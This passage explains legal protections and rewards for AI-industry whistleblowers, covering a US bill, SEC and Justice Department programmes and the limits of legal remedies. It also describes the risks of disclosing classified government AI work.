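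The US bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also make contracts that waive this protection unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold say it probably wouldn't cover highly speculative fears or disclosures to the press. In June 2026 Senators Grassley and Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections, extended to contractors. Congress was still considering the defence bill in early December, according to The Washington Sun (December 2026).

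The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic openly supported SB 53.

Laws of this kind can compensate for some financial losses. A court that finds retaliation may be able to order back pay or reinstate the employee. It could also treat forfeited shares as lost pay, though it would have to decide what they were worth. If a company misled investors about safety, a whistleblower might receive a reward from the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most people who send the Commission information receive nothing, but by mid-2025 it had paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people, an average of about $5 million each.

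A US Justice Department programme pays whistleblowers only for information the department doesn't already have, which gives employees a reason to go there before telling their employer, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). An AI researcher who first raises a problem internally, as most insiders do, could lose a reward if the company reports itself to the department before the researcher does.

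These laws can't remedy some other losses. A judge can't order a former co-author to answer emails or make a research group invite someone to its next project. An employee who resigns because she no longer trusts the company may have no retaliation claim. Even if a court gives a dismissed researcher her job back two years later, the models she worked on will be out of date, and her old colleagues may no longer tell her anything important.

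### Exposing a secret government programme

A person who gives a journalist classified material about a secret state AI programme could face prison or exile, which would matter much more than losing a few years' pay or unvested shares. AI companies already work for armed forces, and one of AIWI's anonymous cases concerned a $200 million Pentagon contract with Anthropic. The immunity for trade secrets doesn't permit anyone to publish classified information. Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance by the NSA in 2013, was charged under the Espionage Act and has lived in Russia ever since. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. These are extreme cases, and a government employee who reports through an authorised channel runs a much smaller risk.
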